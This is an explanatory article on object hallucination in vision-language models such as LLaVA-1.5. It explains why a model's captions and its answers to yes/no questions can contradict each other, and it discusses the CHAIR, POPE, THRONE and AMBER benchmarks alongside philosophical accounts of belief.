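# Why vision-language models invent objects in captions that they deny when asked, and the reverse

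## Two ways to ask a model what is in an image

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and text and writes text in response. People use VLMs to caption photographs, read charts and answer questions about pictures. The models sometimes assert that an image contains an object that is not there, an error researchers call object hallucination. A model can make this error in a free-form description of the whole image but not when it answers a yes/no question about the same object, or the reverse.

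In *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) prompted LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, to describe an image in detail. Its description included a "clock mounted on the wall", but the image had no clock. They then asked the model about the same image, "Is there a clock in the image?", and it answered "No".

A model can also correctly leave an object out of its description, then say the object is there when asked. *THRONE* (Kaul, Li and colleagues, 2024) includes a photograph that LLaVA-1.5 described as showing a man hanging clothes on a line attached to a moving car. Neither the photograph nor the description contained a traffic light, but when asked whether there was one, the model answered "Yes" and added that the man was standing near it.

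### From image to text

Most current VLMs chain together a vision encoder, a projector and a language model, according to *LRCP* (2026), a paper on making such models run more efficiently.

The encoder turns pixels into vectors (lists of numbers). LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. *Counting Circuits* (2026) gives the version as ViT-L/14, which cuts an image into square patches 14 pixels wide. At LLaVA-1.5's resolution of 336 by 336 pixels, this gives a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches. For each patch, CLIP computes a vector that also reflects the patches around it.

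A language model also works on vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word), but they differ in size and meaning from CLIP's. The projector converts CLIP's vectors into the language model's kind. In the original LLaVA, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the projector was a single matrix *W*, which turned the image features *Z* into *H* = *WZ*. For LLaVA-1.5, Liu, Li and colleagues replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network, described in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). Both projectors output a row of "visual tokens", which the language model processes alongside the text of the prompt.

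The language model, in this case Vicuna, then writes the reply. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, describes the loop: the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. For an image *v*, a prompt *q* and a reply *y*, the quantity it computes at step *t* is

$$p(y_t \mid v, q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

that is, the probability of the next token given the image, the prompt and everything the model has written so far.

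Newer models build on this design. Qwen3-VL, from Alibaba's Qwen team (2025), keeps the same three modules. Its projector compresses each two-by-two block of image features into one token, and extra connections carry features from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model. Most models use a pretrained encoder, as Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, but some feed image patches straight to the language model instead. Those models also write their replies one token at a time.

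### Two prompts to one network

A caption request and a presence question (a yes/no question of the form "Is there a clock in the image?") go to the same network with the same weights. Only the text in the formula above differs.

With the presence question, *q* contains the word "clock", and the reply is empty when the model generates its first token, which in practice is "Yes" or "No". With "Describe this image in detail", *q* names no object. The word "clock" appears only if the model selects it over every other continuation at some point in the description. By then, *y* may contain several sentences about a living room, all of which affect the selection. The model can also finish the description without indicating whether there is a clock.

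The model usually processes the image the same way for both prompts. *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?* (Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš, 2024) describes a typical architecture in which the visual tokens come before the text tokens. Most language models compute each position from earlier positions only, so the prompt cannot alter what the network computes at the visual tokens. The contradiction about the clock must therefore arise later, when the network processes the prompt and writes the reply. InstructBLIP, another 2023 model, is an exception because the module that links its encoder to its language model also takes the instruction as input.

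LLaVA-1.5 is a single network, but it learned its short answers and its long descriptions from different material. Liu and colleagues added a request for "a single word or phrase" to short-answer questions in its training data. In one of their examples, a plain question about a man's shirt produces "The man is wearing a yellow shirt", and the same question with the request produces "Yellow". GPT-4 wrote the long descriptions in the data from existing captions and object labels, without seeing the images.

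### Four outcomes for an absent object

A model makes a *generative hallucination* when it mentions an absent object in a free-form description, and a *discriminative hallucination* when it answers "Yes" to a question about whether an absent object is present. Kaul and colleagues call these Type I and Type II hallucinations, though their Type II also includes wrong answers to other fixed-choice questions. There are four possible results when both tests are run on the same image and the same absent object.

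| | Answers "Yes" to the presence question | Answers "No" to the presence question |
|---|---|---|
| **Caption mentions the object** | Consistent hallucination | Caption-only hallucination |
| **Caption does not mention the object** | Question-only hallucination | Correct on both |

The clock is a caption-only hallucination, and the traffic light is a question-only one. Kaul and colleagues give a second caption-only case, in which a model answered that a picture of a fruit stall contained no apples or oranges, then described apples on the left and oranges in the middle and on the right.

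Overall error rates for captions and answers do not determine how often the two contradict each other. Suppose a model mentions 10 out of 100 absent objects in its captions and answers "Yes" to 10 of the same 100 when asked. The model never contradicts itself if these are the same ten objects, but every error is a contradiction if the two sets don't overlap. Distinguishing these cases requires a test that compares the caption and the answer for each object. Most published figures come from two procedures that measure the error rates separately, CHAIR for captions and POPE for questions.

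### CHAIR: counting absent objects in captions

Both procedures rely on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs that Microsoft released in 2014. Annotators wrote captions for each photograph and outlined the objects in it that belong to 80 fixed categories, such as person, dog and dining table.

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). A program splits a caption into words, converts plurals to singulars and looks the words up in a list of synonyms, so that "player" counts as a person. A special rule stops "hot dog" from counting as a dog. The program then compares the objects in the caption with those that annotators outlined in the image and those mentioned in captions written by people. It needs both sources because each omits some objects. The annotators outlined dining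 tables but not coffee tables, which caption writers also call tables, and caption writers leave out many objects that the annotators outlined. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using either source alone inflated the hallucination rate, because some objects that were present were counted as hallucinations.

CHAIR yields two numbers:

- CHAIR-I = absent objects mentioned ÷ all objects mentioned
- CHAIR-S = captions with at least one absent object ÷ all captions

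In one of their examples, a captioning model wrote that a woman was talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, and there was no bench. The caption mentions three objects (person, phone, bench), one of them absent, so its CHAIR-I is 1/3 and its CHAIR-S is 1. Over a set of captions the two numbers can diverge, as in this invented set of four:

| Caption | Objects mentioned | Of these, absent |
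|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 0 |
| D | 8 | 3 |
| **Total** | **20** | **4** |

CHAIR-I is 4/20, or 20%, and CHAIR-S is 2/4, or 50%. If each caption contained one of the four errors, CHAIR-I would stay at 20% but CHAIR-S would rise to 100%.

CHAIR-S also rises with caption length, since a longer caption has more chances to include an error, and this affects comparisons across years. The captioning models of 2018 wrote single sentences, and on the standard test split, 7.4% to 17.7% of those sentences had a hallucinated object. When Chen, Yang and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 write detailed descriptions of 500 COCO images, CHAIR-S was 49.0%, but CHAIR-I was 14.3%, only a little above the worst of the 2018 models (12.9%). Most of the apparent deterioration is probably due to longer text. Because CHAIR-S depends on caption length, Geigle and colleagues report only CHAIR-I.

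The prompt also has a large effect, so a CHAIR score is hard to interpret without its prompt and length limit. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) ran the original LLaVA with "Generate a short caption of the image" and again with "Provide a brief description of the given image". With the second prompt, CHAIR-I rose from 10.5% to 18.8% and the captions were about 40% longer. A setup that *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) calls standard uses the prompt "Please help me describe the image in detail" and allows up to 512 new tokens.

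Word matching also causes errors. Kaul and colleagues note that CHAIR counts "toilet seat" as a chair because "seat" is on the synonym list. In the fruit-stall description, it treats the remark that the display would appeal to customers as a claim that a person is in the picture. Long modern descriptions contain many such remarks, so some of what CHAIR records as generative hallucination is not a claim about the image.

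### POPE: asking about one object at a time

Li and colleagues devised POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) partly to avoid these problems. Scoring a "Yes" or "No" answer requires no synonym list, and the answer's length does not affect the result.

They picked 500 images at random from those in COCO's validation set with more than three annotated objects, and wrote six questions for each. Three concern objects that are present and three concern objects that are absent. They chose the absent objects in three ways, which gives three versions of the test with 3,000 questions apiece:

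- *Random*: any objects from the list that are not in the image.
- *Popular*: the objects most frequent in the dataset as a whole that are missing from this image.
- *Adversarial*: the missing objects that most often appear together with the ones in the image. Laptops, mice and keyboards tend to occur together, so a photograph of a laptop with no mouse beside it invites a question about a mouse.

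The adversarial version is generally the hardest. It is also the closest to the caption problem, because Li and colleagues found that more than half of the objects models hallucinate in captions are ones that often appear with the visible objects.

Scoring treats "Yes" as the positive answer. *Precision* is the share of "Yes" answers that are correct. *Recall* is the share of present objects that get a "Yes". F1 combines them:

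$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Li and colleagues word their definitions differently, but the figures in their tables fit the ones used here. Suppose a model answers "Yes" to 1,350 of the 1,500 questions about present objects and to 300 of the 1,500 about absent ones. Its recall is 90%, its precision is 1,350/1,650, or about 82%, and its F1 is about 86%. Its *false-alarm rate*, the share of questions about absent objects that get a "Yes", is 300/1,500, or 20%. This is the figure that corresponds to discriminative hallucination.

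Precision depends on POPE's even split between present and absent objects. A photograph containing four of the 80 categories lacks the other 76, and POPE asks about only three of those. If the test had ten times as many questions about absent objects and the model still gave a false "Yes" to one in five, precision would fall from 82% to 31% with no change in the model's behavior. Kaul and colleagues criticize POPE for this, arguing that it greatly understates how many false "Yes" answers a model would give over the full list.

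F1 can also be misleading. A model that answers "Yes" to everything has a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 66.7%, which looks like partial competence. LLaVA answered "Yes" more than 95% of the time, so its F1 would be near 66.7% however the question was worded. Li and colleagues nonetheless presented the fact that its F1 stayed between 66.7% and 68.7% under four wordings as a sign of POPE's stability.

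Geigle and colleagues point out that most VLMs were trained on COCO material, so POPE and CHAIR probably both understate hallucination on unfamiliar images. They added a second dataset, Objects365, with 365 categories.

### Objects that a caption leaves out

Leaving a real object out of a caption is not a hallucination. Rohrbach and colleagues observe that captions are summaries, and nobody expects a summary to list everything. They cite evidence that human judges value correctness over detail, though visually impaired users of automatic captions differ on which they prefer.

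Omissions still matter when comparing captions, because the easiest way to avoid hallucinating is to write less. If a photograph has ten annotated objects, a model that mentions two of them and nothing else gets a CHAIR-I of zero, while a model that mentions seven of them plus one absent object gets 12.5%. The first model scores better, though its caption is far less informative. Kaul and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that names one object correctly in one image, writes "A natural scene" for all the others, and gets a perfect score.

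Precision and recall also apply to captions, and they show the trade-off. A caption's precision is the share of the objects it mentions that are in the image, which is 1 minus CHAIR-I. Its recall is the share of annotated objects that it mentions, which Geigle and colleagues report as object coverage. In the example above, the first caption has 100% precision and 20% recall, and the second has 87.5% precision and 70% recall.

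However, recall means slightly different things in the two tests. If a model answers "No" when asked about a dog that is in the image, it is wrong, but a caption may leave the dog out only because it is short. The same caution applies to the bottom row of the four-outcome table, since a caption that doesn't mention a clock doesn't state that there is none.

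## What it would mean for an answer to show what the model perceives

LLaVA-1.5 put a clock in its caption and then denied that there was one. Asking which reply shows what the model "really perceives" assumes that the phrase has a clear meaning. For a VLM it can mean at least three things:

- *The encoder carries the information.* CLIP's vectors for images with a clock differ from its vectors for images without one, regularly enough for a simple classifier to tell them apart.
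- *The language model can read the information out.* Under at least one prompt, the reply depends on whether the image contains a clock.
- *The model acts on the information across prompts.* Its captions, answers and counts all fit the same view of whether there is a clock.

Researchers do not always make clear whether what a model perceives means what its vision encoder captures or what its language model can use. Chen and colleagues argue that training LLaVA-1.5 on a stronger model's descriptions makes it hallucinate, because the descriptions contain details beyond its "perceptual capacity". In their illustration, the stronger model mentions a mouse near a laptop and a floor lamp in the background. LLaVA-1.5, trained on such descriptions, invents a mirror and a poster. This could happen because CLIP, its vision encoder, did not encode the mouse, or because CLIP encoded it but the language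 model could not use it.

A model that says "No" to everything would also be right about the clock, so the correct "No" does not show that the model can read out whether there is a clock. Showing that would require hanging a clock in the same room, asking again and getting a "Yes".

A model can also misperceive. If a round plate on the wall produces vectors much like a clock's, the model will probably mention a clock in its caption and say "Yes" when asked if there is one. Both replies would be false, but they would not contradict each other, because both would reflect what the encoder passed on.

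### Conditions for calling an internal state a belief

Philosophers have a related problem with text-only language models, which is to say when such a model believes something. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that an internal state should meet, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree. Applied to the claim that an image contains a clock, they come to roughly this:

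- *Accuracy*: the state is mostly right in cases where one would expect the model to be right, such as large objects in plain view.
- *Coherence*: the state gives the same verdict on "There is a clock" and "A clock is in the picture", and the opposite verdict on "There is no clock".
- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading the state works for clocks, dogs and traffic lights.
- *Use*: the model relies on the state when it produces its output, so changing the state changes what the model writes.

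Researchers look inside the model because the usual ways of finding out what a person believes do not work on it. An economist can offer someone a bet on a claim and see whether they take it, but a language model cannot collect the winnings. Researchers can, however, inspect all of the model's internal vectors. They do this with probes, which are small separate models used to predict something from an internal vector, such as whether a statement is true.

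Herrmann and Levinstein's earlier work shows why accuracy isn't enough. Other researchers had built probes that distinguished true statements from false ones with high accuracy. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had detected something that coincided with truth in the original statements. Similarly, a probe meant to detect clocks could be detecting living rooms instead.

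It could also detect the wrong kind of state. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that beliefs differ from other representations because they are correct only if they are true. A state that marks "clock" as a likely next word might be easy to find while LLaVA-1.5 describes a living room. But that state would not be a belief that there is a clock, because it can be correct even if the room has no clock, as "clock" may still be a likely word.

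### The answer as the truer reply

Three research teams that compared LLaVA-1.5's captions with its short answers trust the answers more. Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, conclude that some caption errors come from the language prior (what the model expects to come next from text alone) rather than from misreading the image. Han, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*, write that the model "often reveals accurate visual grounding" when it is limited to a short answer. Chen and colleagues call the prior's influence "language inertia" and say the model has a latent ability to check its own claims.

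They give different reasons for the answer's advantage. According to Chen and colleagues, the language prior has less influence when the question names the object. Han and colleagues think that yes/no questions are easier, and that a long caption gives the model more freedom to make mistakes. Sun and colleagues point to LLaVA-1.5's training on short-answer prompts. If that is the main reason, the answer may be better only because the model was trained to give short answers, and a model trained differently could be more reliable in its captions.

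Sun and colleagues also tried to measure the language prior directly. They had LLaVA-1.5 caption an image, then ran the same caption through the model without the image and compared the next-token probabilities at each step. Many barely changed, and within a sentence the image mattered more for the first few tokens than for later ones. However, they show this for a single image, and a small change doesn't mean that the image had no influence on a word. The model wrote the earlier part of the caption using the image, so a phrase like "a living room with a fireplace" already contains much of what the image showed. Many tokens are also words such as "of", which are predictable from grammar.

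A presence question can also bias the answer, because it suggests the object to the model. In an extreme case, the original LLaVA answered "Yes" to nearly every question on POPE, and few people would take those answers as a record of what it perceived. LLaVA-1.5 is much less prone to this, but it still said "Yes" when asked about the traffic light.

### The caption as the behaviour that counts

Kaul and colleagues call the ability to write coherent free-form text "a key quality" of VLMs and object that benchmarks with yes/no or multiple-choice answers don't test it. A person who reads in a caption that there is a clock on the wall has no reason to ask whether there is one, so they never see the model correctly answer "No".

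This argument is about which errors matter, and it doesn't imply that the caption shows what the model perceives. Kaul and colleagues want to reduce both kinds of error. How much each kind matters also depends on the user. Errors in captions matter more to someone who relies on captions to browse photographs, while errors in answers matter more to someone who points a phone at a shelf and asks whether it holds any peanut butter.

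If perceiving a thing means acting on it, then what the model writes unprompted might be better evidence of what it perceives than its reply to a question that names the object. Kaul and colleagues do not make this stronger claim, but one could defend it. On this view, the model did take the image to contain a clock, and it answered "No" because of the question's format. Asking it instead how many clocks there are, or where the clock is, should then often lead it to report a clock again.

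### One signal with two thresholds

Perhaps neither the caption nor the yes-or-no answer is a better guide to what the model perceives. Suppose the network estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely each object is to be in the image. The model mentions an object in a caption if the estimate is above 0.3, but says "Yes" when asked about it only if the estimate is above 0.5. If the estimate for a clock is 0.4, the model includes the clock in the caption and denies it when asked, even though the estimate has not changed. The idea comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say "Yes".

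Chen and colleagues' training method already treats the model's answers as matters of degree. They ask the model whether a sentence mentions objects that are not in the image, and score the sentence by the probability the model gives to "No". A sentence that gets 0.9 therefore scores higher than one that gets 0.6, although the model would answer "No" for both.

Two fixed thresholds cannot explain both of LLaVA-1.5's contradictions, however. The caption threshold would have to be lower than the question threshold to explain the clock, but higher to explain the traffic light, which the model left out of its caption but said was there. So either the signal is noisy or the thresholds change. For example, a few sentences about a living room might reduce the visual evidence the model needs to write "clock".

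If the model's threshold for reporting an object moves with the preceding text, the effect is hard to distinguish from a language prior. It is still disputed whether answers separate present objects from absent ones better than captions do, or whether the model is just more cautious when it answers.

### Different information for different tasks

Alternatively, the model may have no single view about the clock. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, argue that people are often in this position. They ask whether any English word ends in "mt". The question takes some thought, even for people who can spell "dreamt". If told beforehand that "dreamt" ends in "mt", they might have said they already knew that. They had the information, but it was not available for answering that question. A presence question may similarly help a VLM by supplying the word "clock".

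In the "dreamt" case, though, people only fail to come up with an answer. The clock case involves two conflicting claims, so it is closer to another of Elga and Rayo's examples, a witness to a crime. At line-ups, she confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces. With a police artist, she just as confidently produces a sketch of a man with a fat, beardless face. If she believes that the perpetrator had a beard, the sketch makes no sense, and if she believes that he didn't, her line-up choices make no sense. If she were unsure, we would expect her to hesitate, but she doesn't. Saying that she believes both is not enough, because that would also describe a second witness who picks beardless men and produces sketches of bearded ones.

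Elga and Rayo's solution is an "access table", which lists the information available to someone in each kind of situation. False information counts too. A table for LLaVA-1.5 might look like this:

| Situation | Living-room image | Moving-car image |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the image | There is a clock on the wall | Nothing about a traffic light |
| Answering a question about the object | There is no clock | There is a traffic light near the man |

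The model is inconsistent about an object in both images. With one, it mentions the object in its caption but denies it when asked, and with the other it does the reverse. The table shows which image is which.

The weakness of this approach is that a table with enough rows can fit anything. With a separate row for every wording of every prompt, the table would only list the model's replies. Elga and Rayo therefore want rows broad enough to describe behaviour systematically, which for a VLM might mean one row for all presence questions and one for all requests for a description. They leave open what produces the pattern, so the rows need not match separate parts of a mind or a network. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes Elga and Rayo's approach from one that explains limited access by how a thinker processes representations. The processing explanation suits most VLMs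 well, since the two prompts change only the processing after the visual tokens.

Schwitzgebel reaches a similar position from the ordinary notion of belief. *In-between Believing* (Schwitzgebel, 2001) argues that sometimes it is not quite accurate to say either that a person believes something or that they don't. He suggests treating belief as a matter of dispositions, or how a person tends to act and react. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, he applies this to people who sincerely say one thing and act as if they thought another. His main example is Juliet, who argues that all races are equally intelligent but whose spontaneous reactions are racist.

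A draft of *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* lists other philosophers' views on what Juliet believes. Zimmerman says that she believes in equality and that something less than belief drives her reactions. Sun, Han and Chen's teams take a similar view of models when they trust the answer and blame the caption on the language prior. Hunter thinks she does not believe in equality, which is closer to trusting the caption. Rowbottom thinks she switches back and forth.

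Whether a probe could settle such a case depends on what belief is. If belief is only a pattern of behaviour, nothing inside LLaVA-1.5 could show that the model believed all along that there was no clock. Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, sides with the representationalists, who identify belief with an internal feature that causes the behaviour. A probe might find one such feature or several. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a language model could track the truth piecemeal, in which case it would have beliefs in some sense but no single internal representation of what is true.

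### What each reading predicts

| Reading | Same-object test | Changed prompt or image | Internal probes | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is truer | The model denies most objects it invented and confirms most real ones | Rewording the question rarely changes the answer, but adding the object does | Probes agree with the answer even while the model writes the false word | Captions improve if the model learns to match them to its answers |
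| The caption is what counts | A later "No" does not excuse the caption | Caption errors under everyday prompts matter most | No prediction | Better answers do not guarantee better captions |
| One signal, two thresholds | Contradictions cluster on objects with middling signals | Hiding part of an object affects both replies, at different points | One internal quantity predicts both replies | Fewer false claims mean more omissions, unless the signal improves |
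| No fact apart from the task | Contradictions are stable and can go either way | Replies agree within a kind of task and differ between kinds | A probe trained during one task works poorly during the other | Gains on one task carry over weakly to the other |

A same-object test can make the answer look more accurate than it is. Suppose a model's captions and answers are each wrong about 10% of absent objects, and the errors are independent. If researchers ask only about the objects the captions got wrong, the model will correctly deny 90% of them, even though its answers are no more accurate than its captions. Starting from the answers' errors would make the captions look better by the same amount. A fair comparison therefore has to include objects that the caption left out.

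Changing the image can help distinguish the threshold reading from the task-relative one. Suppose someone gradually fades a real clock out of a photograph. If the threshold reading is right, a single signal should weaken steadily, and the model should stop mentioning the clock at one point and stop answering "Yes" at another. Between those points, it should be unsure in at least one of the two tasks. If it stays as confident in both replies as Elga and Rayo's witness, the threshold reading becomes harder to defend.

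A probe might detect that there is no clock while the model is writing "clock", but this wouldn't show that the model uses that information. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a stricter test by Marks and Tegmark, who changed the internal states that seemed to mark a statement as true or false and checked whether the model's judgments got worse. The equivalent for a VLM would be to change the state that seems to mark a clock as absent. If both the caption and the answer change, they probably draw on the same signal. If only the answer changes, the task-relative reading gains support. Even in text-only models, Marks and Tegmark found that the direction representing truth in the network's vectors seemed to differ between positive and negated statements about cities.

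Chen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on between 2,500 and 10,000 image descriptions written by Qwen3-VL. The model's F1 on POPE's yes-or-no questions fell below the original 85.87%, and fell further as they added data. So training on captions can affect answers, which counts against a strict separation between the two tasks. The result also complicates the view that answers show what the model perceives, because either the model's perception got worse or its answers became a poorer guide to it.

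Kaul and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 to list objects as present or absent, with rough locations for the present ones, before replying. With their larger set of annotations, average precision across object categories in captions rose from 69.9% to 86.1%, and recall from 56.4% to 77.0%. On POPE, precision rose from 81.9% to 89.8%, but recall fell from 90.8% to 83.7%. The POPE result is consistent with the model mainly becoming more reluctant to say "Yes". A higher threshold for reporting objects can't explain the caption results, where precision and recall both improved. In these tests, however, the model also wrote its list before each caption and answer, so the gains may come partly from having the list to consult.

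## Benchmark comparisons across models

If models' captions and answers reflect the same view of an image, models that answer presence questions well should also tend to write accurate captions. Kaul and colleagues tested this by scoring 11 models on captions with THRONE and on presence questions with POPE, and concluded that progress on one task does not carry over to the other. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, scored nine models on both tasks, and their figures suggest a much closer link.

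### How THRONE scores a caption

Each model gets the prompt "Describe this image in detail." for each of the 5,000 photographs in COCO's 2017 validation set. A text-only language model then reads the caption and judges, for each of COCO's 80 categories, whether the caption describes it as present in the image. This should avoid CHAIR's mistake of counting the "customers" in the fruit-stall caption as a person.

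Small language models are unreliable judges. Kaul and colleagues found that two sizes of the same model could give different answers about one caption, and that one model's answer could change when they reworded the question. They therefore use three sizes of FLAN-T5, an open family of language models, with 250 million to 3 billion parameters. They ask each model whether there is, for example, a clock in the image, whether the text implies that there is one, and whether the text explicitly mentions one. This gives nine answers for each pairing of a caption and a category. A pairing counts toward the score only if all nine answers agree.

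For most models, 2% to 4% of the pairings drop out. Even this small share matters, because 2.4% of 80 categories is about two per caption, and a caption seldom describes more than a handful of the 80 as present. LLaVA 1.3, an earlier version, has an overall precision of 80.5% if the judges must be unanimous and 76.4% if five of nine votes are enough.

Comparing the verdicts with COCO's annotations gives a precision and a recall for each category. The main score uses the average of each over the categories, so toasters count for as much as people. It combines the two averages as

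$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{0.25 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

which gives precision more weight than F1 does. A model with 80% precision and 60% recall scores 75.0%. Swap the two figures and it scores 63.2%, although F1 is 68.6% in both cases.

### Eleven models on THRONE and POPE

All 11 models are built on language models of about seven billion parameters. The last column gives their scores on Objects365, which they were not trained on.

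| Model | Precision, COCO | Recall, COCO | F0.5, COCO | F0.5, Objects365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Mistral | 84.4 | 64.2 | 77.5 | 51.5 |
| LLaVA-v1.3 | 79.9 | 65.3 | 76.5 | 45.9 |
| InstructBLIP | 77.2 | 71.9 | 76.1 | 48.0 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 79.9 | 61.8 | 75.5 | 44.9 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 77.6 | 67.0 | 75.2 | 46.8 |
| LRV-Instruction-v2 | 78.4 | 58.8 | 73.5 | 43.3 |
| Adapter-v2 | 68.2 | 70.6 | 68.7 | 42.8 |
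| Adapter-v2.1 | 67.4 | 71.2 | 68.1 | 42.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.9 | 56.4 | 66.8 | 48.4 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 66.3 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 42.6 |
| Otter-Image | 25.2 | 16.9 | 22.9 | 7.7 |

Kaul and colleagues compare this ranking with POPE's using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The correlation between THRONE and POPE is 0.2. POPE-C, their extended version of POPE, asks about all 80 categories in all 5,000 photographs, and its correlation with THRONE is 0.4.

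The abstract goes further and describes the two kinds of hallucination as "often anti-correlated". A correlation of 0.2 is weak but positive. With only 11 models, the estimates are also very imprecise. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.7 for the correlation of 0.2, and from about −0.3 to 0.8 for the correlation of 0.4. These results are compatible with no relationship or with a fairly strong positive one.

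The negative relationship seems to come from three pairs in the table, each a model and its successor: Adapter-v2 and v2.1, MiniGPT-4 and MiniGPT-v2, and LLaVA-v1.3 and LLaVA-1.5. The successors generally do better on POPE and slightly worse on THRONE. However, the THRONE declines for the first two pairs are only 0.6 and 0.3 points, and MiniGPT-v2 scores higher than MiniGPT-4 (71.7% to 71.3%) if the judges decide by simple majority.

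Only the LLaVA pair shows a large change. LLaVA-1.5 answered POPE questions better than v1.3 (F1 rose from 73.0% to 86.1%), but its captions were less accurate (average precision fell from 79.9% to 69.9%) and less complete (recall fell from 65.3% to 56.4%).

This reverses on Objects365, where LLaVA-1.5 beats its predecessor on precision and recall, MiniGPT-v2 beats MiniGPT-4, and the two Adapters tie. Kaul and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.9 between the COCO and Objects365 scores, but they leave out one model as an outlier. With all 11 models, the scores in the table give a correlation of about 0.7. LLaVA-1.5 changes position the most, from ninth on COCO to second on Objects365. So the best example of answers improving while captions get worse may reflect how LLaVA-1.5 describes COCO photographs rather than a general trade-off.

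### What happens when every category gets a question

Kaul and colleagues base their criticism that POPE understates false "Yes" answers on how far precision falls in POPE-C. LLaVA-1.5's precision is 81.9% on POPE and 58.7% on POPE-C, and LLaVA-v1.3's falls from 58.0% to 7.7%. But precision also depends on the share of questions that concern present objects. If π is that share, *R* the recall and *F* the false-alarm rate, then

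$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi) F}$$

In POPE, π is one half, so the formula reduces to *R*/(*R* + *F*). LLaVA-1.5 has a recall of 90.8% and a precision of 81.9% on POPE, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 20%.

In POPE-C, π is the share of the 80 categories that a typical photograph contains. The estimates below assume that it is 5%, or four categories. If LLaVA-1.5 had kept its recall and false-alarm rate from POPE, its precision would have fallen to 19%. It fell only to 58.7%, which, with the model's recall of 85.7% on POPE-C, implies a false-alarm rate of about 3%. If POPE-C had contained equal numbers of questions about present and absent objects, LLaVA-1.5's precision would have been about 96%, well above its score on POPE. The whole fall in precision is therefore a base-rate effect, large enough to outweigh the questions becoming easier on average. They became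 easier because most of POPE's absent objects are common or go with the scene, whereas the full list includes unlikely ones, such as a giraffe in a living room.

The conclusion doesn't depend on the assumed 5%. Kaul and colleagues do not report π, the share of categories present, but LLaVA-v1.3's 99.2% recall and 7.7% precision on POPE-C imply that π is at most about 7.8%. It would reach that value if the model answered "Yes" about every absent object. Even then, LLaVA-1.5's false-alarm rate would be only about 5%. The calculation assumes that the published precision and recall were computed from all the answers pooled together, not averaged over categories.

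The criticism of POPE still holds for the number of errors. A model with a false-alarm rate of 3% gives about 2.4 false "Yes" answers per photograph when asked about 76 absent categories. With POPE's three questions about absent objects, a false-alarm rate of 20% gives only 0.6. The count across all absent categories is the relevant measure for someone tagging photographs with every category on a list, while POPE's false-alarm rate shows how a model handles a tempting question.

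Sampling has the same effect on captions. When Kaul and colleagues scored captions on POPE's selection of images and categories instead of the full set, LLaVA-1.5's overall precision rose from 68.1% to 81.5%, even though the model had not become any better at describing images.

Because THRONE and POPE-C share their photographs and categories, they allow a more direct comparison. The number of false claims for each object that is present equals *R*(1 − *P*)/*P*, where *P* is precision, and this needs no assumption about π. Per 100 present objects, it comes to:

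| | False claims in captions | False "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.3 | 16 | about 1,190 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 29 | 60 |

The caption column omits claims on which the judges disagreed, so the true figures are probably somewhat higher. Even so, between the two versions false answers fell by a factor of about 20, while false claims in captions nearly doubled. LLaVA-v1.3 answered "Yes" to most questions regardless of the image, and much of its successor's gain on POPE comes from losing this bias. A model can lose it without getting better at recognising objects, so there was little reason to expect its captions to improve too.

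### AMBER: a closer link

*A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) puts benchmarks that combine captions and fixed-choice questions in a separate category, and notes that earlier surveys had paid them little attention. AMBER, which combines the two, has 1,004 images from Unsplash, a stock-photo site, and from the part of COCO whose annotations are not public, so models are less likely to have trained on them. For each image, annotators listed all the visible objects, including backgrounds such as floors and carpets, and absent objects that a model might well hallucinate. The full vocabulary has 337 objects, more than four times COCO's 80.

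The caption prompt is "Describe this image." A program extracts the nouns, keeps those in the vocabulary and computes four numbers:

- *CHAIR*: the share of mentioned objects that are absent, averaged over captions.
- *Cover*: the share of the annotated objects that the caption mentions.
- *Hal*: the share of captions with at least one absent object.
- *Cog*: the share of mentioned objects that are on the annotators' list of likely inventions.

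AMBER's yes/no part has 4,924 questions about whether an object is present, 7,628 about attributes such as colour or number, and 1,664 about whether two objects touch. Every presence question concerns an absent object, so a model that always answers "No" would get all of them right. Some of the other questions have the answer "Yes". AMBER computes F1 over all the questions with "No" as the positive answer, whereas POPE uses "Yes".

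| Model | CHAIR in captions | False "Yes" about absent objects | F1, all yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 4.6 | 10.4 | 87.4 |
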